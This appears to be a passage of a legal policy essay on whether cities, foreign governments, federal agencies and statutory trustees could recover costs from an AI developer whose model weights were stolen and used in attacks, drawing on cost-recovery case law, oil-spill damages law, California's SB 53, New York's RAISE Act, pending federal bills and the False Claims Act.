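A city's claim for its emergency spending usually fails because of a separate rule, which New York's courts call the free public services doctrine. In March 1981 four railroad tank cars of liquefied petroleum gas derailed near Flagstaff, Arizona, and the fire department evacuated people up to a mile away. The city sued the railroad for $41,954.81 in overtime, equipment, medical staff and food for the evacuees. Judge Kennedy held in *City of Flagstaff v. Atchison, Topeka & Santa Fe Ry. Co.* (1983) that the public pays for such services even when someone's negligence makes them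 necessary.

Kennedy thought a different rule would upset the plans of businesses and their insurers, who expect to compensate injured people but not to reimburse fire departments. Taxes already spread that cost over the whole community, which he considered sensible and fair. He also followed *Standard Oil* in leaving questions of public finance to legislatures, which can change the rule.

The rule applies even to disasters that a city could hardly have budgeted for. In January 1982 an Air Florida jet hit a bridge in Washington, D.C., and fell into the Potomac River, killing 78 people. The city said it had spent more than $750,000 on rescuing survivors, recovering bodies and raising the plane. It argued that airlines and their passengers should bear this cost, rather than whichever city was in the plane's path. Judge Edwards (1984) rejected the claim in *District of Columbia v. Air Florida,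 Inc.* for much the same reasons as Kennedy. The city settled its claim for the damaged bridge separately.

In 1984, New York's highest court also refused to make the electricity company Con Edison pay the extra wages of New York City's police, firefighters and hospital staff after the company's negligence blacked out the whole city for 25 hours. Judge Wesley (2013) followed that decision in *County of Erie v. Colgan Air, Inc*, after a plane crashed into a house near Buffalo. Courthouse News Service reported that the county's costs were $800,000.

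There are several exceptions. A statute can allow recovery. In California, for example, a drunk driver who causes an accident can owe up to $12,000 for the emergency response. Courts sometimes infer a right to payment from a federal statute's purpose. In *Wyandotte Transportation v. United States* (1967), the Supreme Court let the government seek more than $3 million for removing a sunken barge full of chlorine from the Mississippi, although the statute on wrecks did not expressly allow this.

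A government can also recover what it spends to protect its own property, such as the cost of keeping a fire started by a railroad out of a national forest. It can recover the cost of ending a public nuisance too, such as toxic waste in a town's drinking water.

Erie County first argued that the plane crash was a public nuisance. Wesley agreed with the trial judge that a general exception for nuisances would defeat the rule, because a skilled lawyer could describe most emergencies as nuisances. He explained that when a town removes someone's leaking waste, it does the polluter's job, whereas responding to a sudden disaster is the government's own job.

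Some of Kennedy's reasons are more convincing than others. The main reason businesses do not expect a bill from the fire department is that courts refuse to let cities send one. Spreading the cost through taxes is also less fair when the developer is in California and the city is in Ohio, because the city's taxpayers may have gained little from the developer's business. The argument for leaving the matter to legislatures is stronger, because they can set limits in advance. After an oil spill, for example, a federal statute lets US state and local governments claim lost taxes and the net cost of extra public services.

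### The cost of responding to AI-assisted attacks

Under this rule, the city in our example would probably have to pay the $2 million in overtime itself. Sending ambulances to a more distant hospital is a normal emergency service, whether the nearest one closed because of a storm or a stolen model.

The city's best reply is *Cincinnati v. Beretta* (2002), in which Ohio's highest court let a city sue gun makers for the cost of police and medical services. The court distinguished a single accident, such as the derailment in Flagstaff, from misconduct that continues. The city would point to 400 attacks over eight months. The developer would answer that it made one mistake, which ended when the spies copied the weights. That answer seems right if the developer reported the theft promptly. But if it kept the theft secret while hospitals were closing, its misconduct continued.

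The exception for a government's own property is more useful. Suppose the city's security staff work 1,000 extra hours at $150 an hour, spending 600 hours keeping the gang out of the city's network and 400 helping the private hospital. The city could reasonably claim $90,000 of the $150,000. It would need records that separate the two jobs, which staff may not think to keep in an emergency. It should claim only the extra hours, because it would have paid for the regular hours anyway.

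The nuisance exception might cover finding software that the gang has left hidden in computers, because such software is a continuing danger, like buried waste. But the duty to remove it normally falls on the gang or the computers' owners, so a court may not accept that the city was doing the developer's job.

Federal agencies would have even more trouble charging for their help. The FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency assist victims of attacks without billing them. If they billed the developer instead, the developer would cite both *Standard Oil* and the public-services rule. A large theft might therefore cost the federal government hundreds of millions of dollars in investigations and technical help that it has no clear right to recover.

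### Foreign governments in US courts

Much of the harm may fall on other countries. In 2022 ransomware disabled Costa Rica's tax and customs systems, and the president declared a national emergency. If the gang in our scenario carried out a similar attack with a model stolen in the United States, Costa Rica might want to sue the developer in a US court.

A foreign government could sue in US courts for damage to its own property. The Supreme Court held that foreign governments can sue there in *The Sapphire*, a case about a collision with an American ship that damaged a French naval vessel in San Francisco harbor in 1867.

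*Pfizer v. India* (1978) confirmed that a foreign government can also sue under a US statute. India, Iran and the Philippines accused Pfizer and other drug companies of fixing antibiotic prices. The antitrust laws give triple damages to any "person" harmed by price fixing. The Supreme Court held five to three that "person" includes a foreign government that buys goods, partly because companies would otherwise have less reason to treat foreign customers honestly. The dissenters would have left the question to Congress, which in 1982 limited most foreign governments to their actual losses. The Court also noted that only governments that the United States recognizes and is at peace with can sue in US courts.

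In *Pfizer*, the governments sued as buyers. Foreign governments have had much less success with parens patriae suits, which they bring on behalf of their people. In *Estados Unidos Mexicanos v. DeCoster* (2000), Mexico accused a large egg farm in Maine of discriminating against Mexican workers. The complaint resembled Puerto Rico's in *Snapp*, but a federal appeals court held that Mexico could not bring it without clear permission from Congress, a treaty or the Supreme Court. Mexico could still complain to Washington, but US states gave up diplomacy when they joined the union, so a lawsuit may be their only way to protect residents elsewhere.

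A foreign government cannot easily avoid this by suing for what it spent on its injured citizens. Several have sued tobacco companies over the cost of treating smokers, but the Congressional Research Service (2007) reported that none had succeeded in US federal courts. In 2001 a federal appeals court rejected claims by Guatemala, Nicaragua and Ukraine because their losses were an indirect result of the smokers' injuries. Costa Rica's claim for the cost of treating patients after an attack on its hospitals would face the same objection.

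Lost taxes are even harder to recover. Canada sued the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds over a smuggling scheme that had reduced its tax revenue and raised its policing expenses. In 2001 a federal appeals court dismissed the case under the revenue rule, which keeps US courts from enforcing other countries' tax laws. Costa Rica would argue that the gang had stopped businesses from earning money rather than helped anyone evade tax. But a US judge would still have to work out how much tax Costa Rica should have collected.

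The developer might also argue that the case belongs abroad. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide subsidiary's plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people in 1984, India passed a law that let it represent all the victims, and sued in New York. A federal judge sent the case to India, where the company settled for $470 million. The developer's argument would be weaker after a theft of weights, because the evidence about its security would be in the United States, whereas the Bhopal plant and most of the witnesses and victims were in India.

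A foreign country can instead change its own law and sue at home. Canadian provinces passed statutes that let them recover the cost of treating smokers as a group, using statistics instead of each patient's records. In 2025 a Canadian court approved a settlement in which three tobacco companies will pay C$32.5 billion, most of it to the provinces and territories. A similar law for stolen models could work against a developer with offices and customers in the country, though the government would still have to separate the harm added by the stolen model from the harm that would have happened anyway.

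### Mexico's suit against US gun makers

In 2021 Mexico sued seven US gun manufacturers and a distributor in a federal court in Massachusetts over crimes that others had committed in Mexico with their guns. Officials said the damages could reach $10 billion. The claims included negligence, public nuisance and defective products (Celis, 2025, *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. et al. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos (Mexico)*). Mexico argued that the companies had failed to take reasonable care to keep their guns from traffickers who supply drug cartels. It wanted compensation for its own losses, including extra spending on police, soldiers and health care.

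Mexico's suit against gun makers depended on the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, a 2005 federal statute that blocks most lawsuits against gun makers over crimes committed with their products. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) explains that the statute has an exception for a company that knowingly breaks a law on selling or marketing guns and thereby causes the harm. Mexico relied on this exception and accused the makers of aiding dealers who sold illegally to traffickers.

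A federal appeals court accepted this in 2024, and also held that Mexico's extra security spending was a direct enough result of the trafficking. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision in June 2025 (SCOTUSblog, *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*, 2025), finding that Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the makers aided illegal sales. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a manufacturer is not an accomplice to every independent shop that it fails to make obey the law (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson*, 2025).

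Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson added that Mexico had not identified the dealers who broke the law. In her view, Mexico was blaming a whole industry for practices that "legislatures and voters have declined to prohibit" (Howe, 2025, *Justices reject Mexico's suit against gun manufacturers*). Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* points out that gun makers can still face suits that fit the statute's exceptions.

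The decision would do little to protect an AI developer, because the 2005 statute covers only the gun industry. The Court did not rule on the appeals court's view of whether Mexico's spending was too indirect a result of the companies' conduct. A foreign government suing over stolen weights could also describe a single theft from one company, which would answer Jackson's complaint about vague accusations. The tobacco cases and the revenue rule would still be obstacles. If such suits became a serious threat, AI developers might ask Congress for protection like the gun makers'.

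### The federal government as customer, protector and possible co-defendant

The federal government would have the most resources of any plaintiff, but it might be reluctant to sue a developer it depends on. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. If a developer broke a promise to a federal agency to protect its model weights, the agency could sue for breach of contract, which avoids many of the problems with a negligence claim. It could also sue under the False Claims Act if the developer had lied about its security to get paid. But an agency that uses the model may prefer to have the security fixed and keep its supplier in business.

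The government is also supposed to protect the developer from foreign spies, and may have failed. An agency might have known about the break-in and not warned the developer, or the spies might have stolen a copy held by government testers. In such cases the developer would try to make the government share the cost.

The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the United States for its employees' negligence, and in *United States v. Yellow Cab* (1951) the Supreme Court held that a defendant can use it to demand that the government contribute to the damages. Suppose a patient wins $10 million from the developer, and the judge finds the government 30% responsible. In a US state that divides damages by fault, the developer might recover $3 million from the government.

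The developer would first have to get past an exception for decisions that involve judgment about public policy. The exception would probably protect an agency that kept quiet about the spies so that it could go on watching them, but it might not protect one that broke a specific rule on how to store the weights. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court let a family sue over a polio vaccine because officials had allegedly approved it without test data that the rules required.

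The US National Security Agency lost control of EternalBlue, a tool it had developed for breaking into Windows computers, and an unknown group published it in April 2017. A month later, the WannaCry ransomware used it to spread around the world. British officials estimated that WannaCry cost the National Health Service £92 million in lost work and computer repairs. Britain could not have recovered this money from the US government under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which excludes injuries suffered in a foreign country even if the carelessness occurred in the United States. A private developer that lost an equally dangerous model would not have this exemption.

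The developer might also claim to share the government's immunity. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected makers of military equipment if they follow reasonably precise specifications approved by the government and warn it of dangers they know about. A developer would have a serious argument if it had stored its weights exactly as the Pentagon required, but not if it had ignored those requirements.

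Courts have already dealt with the theft of data that the government and a contractor both held. Hackers used a password stolen from a contractor, KeyPoint, to take the records of more than 21 million people from the federal Office of Personnel Management, which announced the theft in 2015. In 2019 an appeals court allowed claims against the agency and KeyPoint, and refused to let KeyPoint share the government's immunity. The government and KeyPoint's owner later settled for $63 million. The plaintiffs could rely on a privacy statute that allows damages against federal agencies, but the statute would not help a hospital that a gang had attacked with a stolen model.

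## Statutes that name a plaintiff and set the amount

Judges who rejected claims by cities and the federal government often said that legislatures should decide who pays for public losses. Congress decided this for soldiers' medical care in 1962 and for victims of price fixing in 1976, but no statute appears to do so for victims of stolen model weights. The most complete precedent for such a statute is the law on oil spills, which also damage things that nobody owns, such as seabirds and the open sea.

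### How oil-spill law works

Under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, the federal, US state, tribal and foreign governments that act as trustees of natural resources for the public can sue for damage to those resources. A trustee can claim for dead seabirds without owning them or finding a resident affected by their loss. Hotels and fishing businesses can claim their lost profits separately, even if the oil never touched their property, which an ordinary negligence suit would rarely allow.

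The trustees can claim the cost of restoring or replacing the resource, the value the public loses until it recovers, and the reasonable cost of assessing the damage. The company can make up for the temporary loss in kind, so nobody has to put a dollar value on it. Suppose oil kills 100 acres of marsh, and the replanted marsh takes five years to grow back. The public has lost 500 acre-years. The trustees can ask for another 20 acres elsewhere that will last 25 years, which is also 500 acre-years. Real calculations allow for partial recovery and give less weight to later years.

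The trustees also need a baseline, which federal regulations define as the condition the resource would have been in without the spill. A court would need the same kind of baseline after a theft of weights. If the trustees follow the regulations, the court presumes that their assessment is right unless the company disproves it. Under a similar presumption after a theft, the developer would have to prove how many attacks the gang would have managed with an open-weight model.

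The company is liable even if it was careful, though the act caps what it owes unless it was grossly negligent or broke a federal safety rule. It has a defence if an outsider was solely to blame and it had taken precautions against what outsiders might foreseeably do. A developer that guarded its weights badly could not meet that condition. The trustees must spend the money they recover for damaged resources on restoration, so a legislature can't use it to fill a budget gap, as many did with the tobacco settlement.

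### Fur seals and surveys

An older statute on hazardous waste gave trustees similar claims, but the Interior Department's regulations limited recovery to the cost of restoration or the lost value of using the resource, whichever was less. In *Ohio v. U.S. Department of the Interior* (1989), a federal appeals court said that if a spill wiped out a colony of fur seals, the trustees might recover only the market price of the pelts, about $15 each.

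The court struck down the limit because Congress had preferred restoration, even where it cost more than the resource's market value. It allowed exceptions where restoration was impossible or its cost was grossly disproportionate to the resource's value. Trustees are therefore in a better position than the farm owners in *Peevyhouse*, who got only $300 because their land had lost only that much value.

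The court also objected to the department's limits on non-use value. As Conversable Economist's *Contingent Valuation and the Deepwater Horizon Spill* (2018) explains, people may care about protecting a place they have never visited and probably never will. Hotel bookings and fish prices don't reflect this value, so economists try to measure it by contingent valuation, a survey that asks people what they would pay to protect the resource. The court allowed trustees to use such surveys.

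The *Exxon Valdez* had spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska a few months earlier. Economists working for Alaska used a survey to estimate that US households would pay about $2.8 billion in total to prevent another such spill. Exxon settled the governments' civil claims for $900 million in 1991. It also paid other economists to examine the survey method, and they attacked it.

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) had to write the rules for assessing oil spills, so it asked a panel led by the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow whether the surveys could be trusted. In 1993 the panel concluded that a good survey was reliable enough for a court to start from. It wanted researchers to interview a random sample, preferably in person, and ask people to vote on a program with a stated cost rather than name a sum. It also wanted proof that people would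 pay more to prevent greater damage.

### The Deepwater Horizon study

BP's Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010 released 134 million gallons of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. A team working for the government trustees spent more than three years designing a survey, which Richard Bishop and 19 co-authors summarized in the journal *Science* in 2017. Nearly 150 interviewers visited households across the country between October 2013 and July 2014. They completed 3,656 interviews, a response rate of 48%.

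The interviewers described the Gulf before the accident and the injuries from the spill. They said another spill would happen within 15 years and described a program that would prevent the same injuries. Each person then voted for or against the program at a one-time tax that the researchers had picked at random from five amounts. Some people heard only about oiled marshes, dead birds and lost recreation trips, while others also heard about injuries to dolphins, deep-water corals, snails, young fish and young sea turtles.

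| One-time tax | Voted yes, shorter list of injuries | Voted yes, longer list |
|---|---|---|
| $15 | 52.2% | 57.7% |
| $65 | 43.5% | 48.8% |
| $135 | 35.6% | 38.0% |
| $265 | 28.3% | 34.6% |
| $435 | 24.2% | 28.1% |

A yes vote shows only that a household would pay at least the stated tax, so the team calculated a lower limit for the average. With the longer list, 28.1% accepted $435, and the calculation assumes that they would not have paid a dollar more. Support at $265 was 6.5 percentage points higher, so another 6.5% count as willing to pay $265, and so on down the column. The 42.3% who refused even $15 count as zero:

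0.281 × $435 + 0.065 × $265 + 0.034 × $135 + 0.108 × $65 + 0.089 × $15 ≈ $152

The published average is $153 per household, or $17.2 billion across the 112.6 million households the sample represented. About four-fifths of that total comes from the 28.1% who accepted the highest tax, so it would fall sharply if many of them would not actually have paid.

Co-author Kerry Smith described the figure in W. P. Carey School of Business' *Value of damage caused by BP oil spill* (2017) as what households would pay to prevent a similar spill. That isn't quite the same as the value of what the first spill destroyed, although the trustees used the figure as evidence of that value.

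BP settled in April 2016 for $20.8 billion, including $8.8 billion for natural resources, a remarkable sum for a loss that had no private owner. The $8.8 billion was about half of the survey's estimate. The details of the negotiations are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the survey raised the amount or the two sides would have agreed on it anyway.

### What critics say about the surveys

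Survey respondents don't have to pay what they say they would, and in experiments people often promise more than they hand over when the request is real. Defenders of these surveys reply that people have reason to answer a yes-or-no question honestly if they think the government may act on it and then tax them. The Deepwater Horizon team therefore wrote to each household on the Commerce Department's letterhead and told people that officials had not yet decided on the program. Some people may still have doubted that their vote in a home interview would affect their taxes.

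Critics' evidence that people ignore the size of the harm has been more damaging. In a study that Exxon funded in the early 1990s, people said they would pay an average of $80 to save 2,000 migratory birds from oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Defenders pointed out that the researchers had recruited people in shopping malls and told them that even 200,000 birds were only about 2% of the population. Someone told that might reasonably have seen little difference between the three numbers.

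The Deepwater Horizon survey did better, with the average rising 12.5%, from $136 for the shorter list to $153 for the longer one. It is harder to say whether that increase is enough, because economic theory does not predict how much more people should pay to save dolphins as well as birds. Jerry Hausman, an MIT economist and one of the method's best-known critics, subtitled a 2012 article on it "From Dubious to Hopeless".

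The surveys can also underestimate the loss. Someone who has already lost something should arguably receive what they would have accepted in exchange for it, and people usually ask for much more to give something up than they would pay to get it. The 1993 panel preferred to use what people would pay because that figure was more cautious. A careful survey seems able to show whether a loss is closer to $1 billion or $20 billion. That is better than using the price of the pelts, but it still leaves lawyers a wide range to negotiate.

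### A trustee for lost security

Congress could name a trustee for the public's security after a theft of weights, perhaps the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency or each US state's attorney general. The trustee could not restore that security, because nobody can recall the copies. But it could ask for an equivalent, as a natural resource trustee can ask for extra acres of marsh to make up for damaged ones.

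Suppose the theft exposed 1,200 hospitals to a higher risk of attack for eight months, a loss of 9,600 hospital-months of security. The developer could pay for defenses that lower the risk by the same amount at 200 hospitals for four years, which also comes to 9,600 hospital-months. This claim covers months already past, unlike abatement in a public nuisance case, so a slow lawsuit does not eliminate it.

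The trustee would need to show how much the theft raised the risk and how much the new defenses would lower it. Both amounts are uncertain, but they are closer than a dollar value for public safety to what security testers already measure.

A survey could add the value that people place on other people's safety. If 130 million households would pay an average of $40 to prevent a similar theft, the total would be $5.2 billion. Part of that might pay for the same losses twice, because respondents would also be considering their own medical care and wages, for which they might sue separately. The interviewers could tell them to assume that the courts would compensate victims, but the earlier examples in this area of law would make that hard to believe.

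Lead time is a much worse candidate for a survey valuation. The trustees in the Gulf could count dead birds and measure oiled marshes before they asked anyone for a valuation. A trustee for the national lead would have to tell people how many months of lead the theft had erased, which experts would dispute, and what the United States could have done with those months, which may be secret. The researchers could at least test whether the answers meant anything by asking some people about a two-month loss and others about an eight-month loss. If both groups would pay about the same, the researchers could not use the survey to price a month of lead.

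Restoration would not solve the problem either. In the earlier example, winning back four months would cost $80 billion, while the theft saved Chinese developers $2 billion. The developer would call the $80 billion grossly disproportionate, and the trustee, with no reliable value for the lead, could not prove otherwise.

### What California's SB 53 says about stolen weights

Unlike oil-spill law, the AI laws now in force set penalties for breaking rules rather than compensation for harm, and victims get none of the money. The table includes the False Claims Act, an older statute on defrauding the government, because it can apply to a developer that lies about its security.

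| Law | Who brings the case | Largest amount | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation | California |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | New York's attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | New York |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | The EU |
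| False Claims Act | The Justice Department or a whistleblower | Three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim | The federal government, less the whistleblower's share |

SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) puts heavier duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased model weights from theft by insiders and outsiders. The developer in our scenario did not protect its weights well.

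If a developer promised that two people would approve every transfer of its weights, then let engineers copy them without that approval, the attorney general could seek up to $1 million per violation. The act does not say whether 50 unapproved transfers are one violation or 50. A developer with $5 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than two hours. The rule also gives developers a reason to promise little in their frameworks, because vague promises are hard to break.

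The developer may not have to report the theft itself, which counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. Under this rule, the developer has nothing to report while the spies keep the stolen weights to themselves, or if the gang only locks a factory's files. Once the developer discovers that a patient has been hurt as a result of the theft, it has 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if more people are in imminent danger. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, so a hospital could not get one that way.

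Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts as an incident, but only if the risk is of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. In our earlier example, the gang's 400 attacks cost $2 billion in total, but the developer would call them 400 incidents of $5 million each. A cyberattack counts only if the model also acted without meaningful human oversight, and a gang that chooses the targets and negotiates the ransoms is arguably overseeing it. A fall in the developer's share price does not count toward the $1 billion.

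The act's whistleblower section has a wider definition that includes thefts leading to property damage. This definition helps determine which employees the act protects, but does not widen what the developer must report.

The definition excludes risks from information that people can already find elsewhere, unless the other source is also an AI model of this kind. This exception favors victims because a developer could defend itself by pointing to a textbook but not to an open-weight model. In a negligence case, by contrast, the existence of the open-weight model might defeat most of the later claims.

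SB 53 may help victims more by giving them evidence than by getting them money. It preserves existing rights and remedies, so an injured patient can still sue for negligence and show the jury that the developer broke its own published rules. But a California city probably could not pass an ordinance to recover its emergency costs from developers, because the act overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulate how developers manage catastrophic risk.

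### New York's RAISE Act

New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 and the final one in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Most of the law copies California's, including the duty to describe how the developer protects unreleased weights and the rule that a theft counts as an incident only if someone dies or is injured. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, instead of California's 15 days. The 72 hours start when the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred.

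Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment cut the act's maximum penalties by 90%. The original maximums were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one.

The amendment also dropped a rule that could have mattered after a theft. According to the business news site PYMNTS, the earlier text limited a developer's liability for harm caused by another person unless the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and a different design or better security could have prevented the harm. A case involving badly guarded weights could meet all three conditions. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, provides only that a developer may still argue that someone else was responsible.

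Victims can't sue under the act, but like SB 53, it preserves their other legal claims. A New York hospital would have to rely on negligence, and the attorney general would have to bring a separate claim, such as public nuisance, to seek more than the act's penalties.

### Larger sums in Brussels and in a vetoed bill

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models with adequate cybersecurity, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers that do not. A developer with $50 billion in worldwide revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum penalty for one violation.

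The fine might not apply in our scenario, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the spies took the model before its release. The Commission could answer that its guidelines treat a model's life as starting with the main training run, and that a duty to protect weights makes little sense if it begins only after the period when they are most tempting to steal. The developer would have a respectable argument from the wording of the exemption. If the Commission won, it would set the fine by the seriousness and length of the violation. European hospitals would still have to sue under their own countries' negligence laws.

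California nearly adopted a law with comparable penalties. SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to protect them against theft, including by sophisticated attackers. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, the attorney general could have sought up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the first penalty could have reached $100 million. The attorney general could also have sued for damages. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of how risky their uses were. The bill's successor is SB 53 (MultiState, *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*).

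A penalty based on training costs rises as developers spend more, so it stays meaningful. But it has little to do with the harm the theft causes. An expensive model might sit unused on a spy agency's computers, while a cheaper one is used to shut down a dozen hospitals.

### Fixed sums for the victims themselves

California's privacy statute already sets damages for careless data storage. If thieves take people's unencrypted personal data because a business failed to take reasonable security measures, each person can claim between $100 and $750, or their actual losses if those are higher. Officials have since raised the dollar limits slightly for inflation. Claimants don't have to prove what the thieves did with the data. A breach affecting a million Californians could therefore cost the business at least $100 million.

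A legislature would find this hard to copy for model weights, which don't identify future victims. The law could instead require the developer to pay a fixed sum, say $500,000, to every organization that the gang attacked with the model. With 400 attacks, the developer would owe $200 million. That would include $125 million for the 250 victims whom the gang would have attacked anyway, but no trial would be needed to identify them. A claim for the fixed sum might be the only one worth filing for a small business with modest losses.

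### Bills in Congress

Congress has worked more on limiting state AI laws than on compensating victims. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*, the draft would block for three years state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but leave common-law remedies and generally applicable laws in place.

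An injured patient could therefore still sue for negligence under the draft, and an attorney general could probably still claim public nuisance. The penalties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act are more at risk, since DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that the draft could override three US state laws on frontier developers. Those penalties are small, and victims might be hurt more by losing the published security promises, which could help them prove carelessness. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thinks its sweeping limits on state laws would make it do more harm than good as written.

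The draft would also require independent audits of large developers twice a year. IAPP's *A View from DC* points out that the draft would shield the auditors from liability. If an auditor carelessly approved weak security around the weights, the victims might be unable to sue a second defendant with the money to pay damages.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes emergency orders that would let the federal government restrict a model posing an imminent catastrophic risk. Each violation would cost up to $10 million per day, so a developer that defied an order for a month could owe $300 million. Such an order might stop a developer from using a dangerous model, but it would not stop a gang that already had a copy.

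The bill would also make emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on those grounds, which might prevent the Justice Department from relying on *Debs* to seek similar restrictions in court. It would bar US states from imposing new substantive duties on developers over catastrophic risks from frontier AI. A state that wanted to create a trustee for lost security might have to do so before the bill passed, or argue that a duty to pay for harm is not a duty the bill bars.

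LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Two Senate bills from 2025 deal directly with liability, but neither appears to have become law. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people, US state attorneys general and the federal government sue over defects. It would probably not help the gang's victims much, because the developer in our scenario never supplied the model to anyone. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits if they published information about their models. It covers mistakes made when professionals such as doctors use AI for their clients, so it would not protect a developer from a theft claim.

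Ramakrishnan notes that legislatures have started to change the liability rules for AI developers, mostly to address harms such as suicides linked to chatbots. He argues that better liability rules would not be enough, and that government or neutral experts need the power to check how developers handle risks before anyone is hurt. This seems right for weight theft, since an inspector who finds unguarded weights can have them moved the same week.

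### When a developer lies to a government customer

The False Claims Act is the existing federal law most likely to make a developer pay for bad security. Congress passed it in 1863 to deal with suppliers that cheated the Union army. It applies to anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for government money, and "knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. The government can recover three times its loss, plus a penalty of roughly $14,000 to $29,000 for each false claim.

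A private person can also sue on the government's behalf. A whistleblower who does so usually gets 15% to 25% of the money recovered if the Justice Department takes over the case, and 25% to 30% if it does not. After a theft of weights, an agency that depends on the developer's model may not want a dispute with the developer, but an engineer who knows that the access controls never existed could receive several million dollars by suing. The Justice Department can still ask a court to dismiss the whistleblower's case.

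A careless developer is liable under the False Claims Act only if it also misstated its security, and under *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) the misstatement must have mattered to the government's decision to pay. If the agency learned that hundreds of employees could copy the weights and kept paying the developer's invoices, the developer would argue that the misstatement didn't matter.

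Since 2021, the Justice Department has run an initiative that uses the False Claims Act against cybersecurity fraud. In July 2025, the gene-sequencing company Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle claims that it sold federal agencies machines with insecure software and misrepresented their security. Illumina denied the allegations. The government did not need to show that hackers had exploited the flaws. Illumina paid about 2.3 times the $4.3 million that the settlement labeled restitution, somewhat less than the triple damages it risked at trial. The former employee who brought the case received $1.9 million.

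Security scores can make a false statement easier to prove. MORSECORP, a defense contractor, reported a score of 104 on a government scale that runs from −203 to 110. A consultant it hired later calculated −142, and the company did not correct its reported score until months after it received a subpoena. It settled for $4.6 million in March 2025. No score for guarding model weights is as well established, although RAND's study proposed five security levels that a contract could cite.

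The amount depends on what the government paid and what it got. Suppose an agency pays a developer $2 million a month for 30 months, and the developer falsely certifies on each invoice that only vetted staff can reach the weights. If a court finds that the service was worth 10% less than the agency paid, the loss is $6 million and the developer owes triple that, $18 million, plus up to about $900,000 in penalties. If the court decides that an insecure model was worthless to the agency, the developer owes $180 million. The $180 million figure is hard to defend if the agency used the model every day.

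Both figures would be the same whether the gang attacked 400 organizations or none. A developer with no government customers would owe nothing under the act, even if it had told everyone else the same lie.

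## Charging for the risk instead of the proven harm

A lawsuit for compensation works only if someone can prove the harm and the defendant can pay for it. After a theft of weights, either condition may fail. A foreign intelligence service may use the model in secret for years, and its targets may never learn which model it used. If someone uses the model to shut down a national power grid, the harm will be obvious, but it may cost many times what the developer owns. Several scholars have therefore looked for ways to charge developers for the risk they create.

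### How insolvency limits the incentive to be careful

Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause $200 billion of harm. Even if the victims won every lawsuit and took everything the developer had, they would recover 2.5 cents for each dollar they lost.

The limit also affects what the developer spends on safety beforehand. In the table, the expected loss is the chance of the disaster multiplied by its cost. The developer can't lose more than $5 billion, so its own expected loss is a fortieth of the public's.

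| Safety program | Cost | Chance of disaster | Public's expected loss | Developer's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

Under strict liability, the developer would choose the basic program. The advanced program costs $40 million more and reduces the developer's own expected loss by only $25 million, although it would reduce the public's expected loss by $1 billion.

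Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law works better here because a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If courts would accept the advanced program as reasonable, the developer can spend $50 million on it and owe no damages. That is cheaper than the basic program, which totals $60 million: $10 million in spending and an expected loss of $50 million. He adds that under negligence law, a company's lawyers can tell its leaders that better precautions offer some protection against bankruptcy, an argument they can't make under strict liability.

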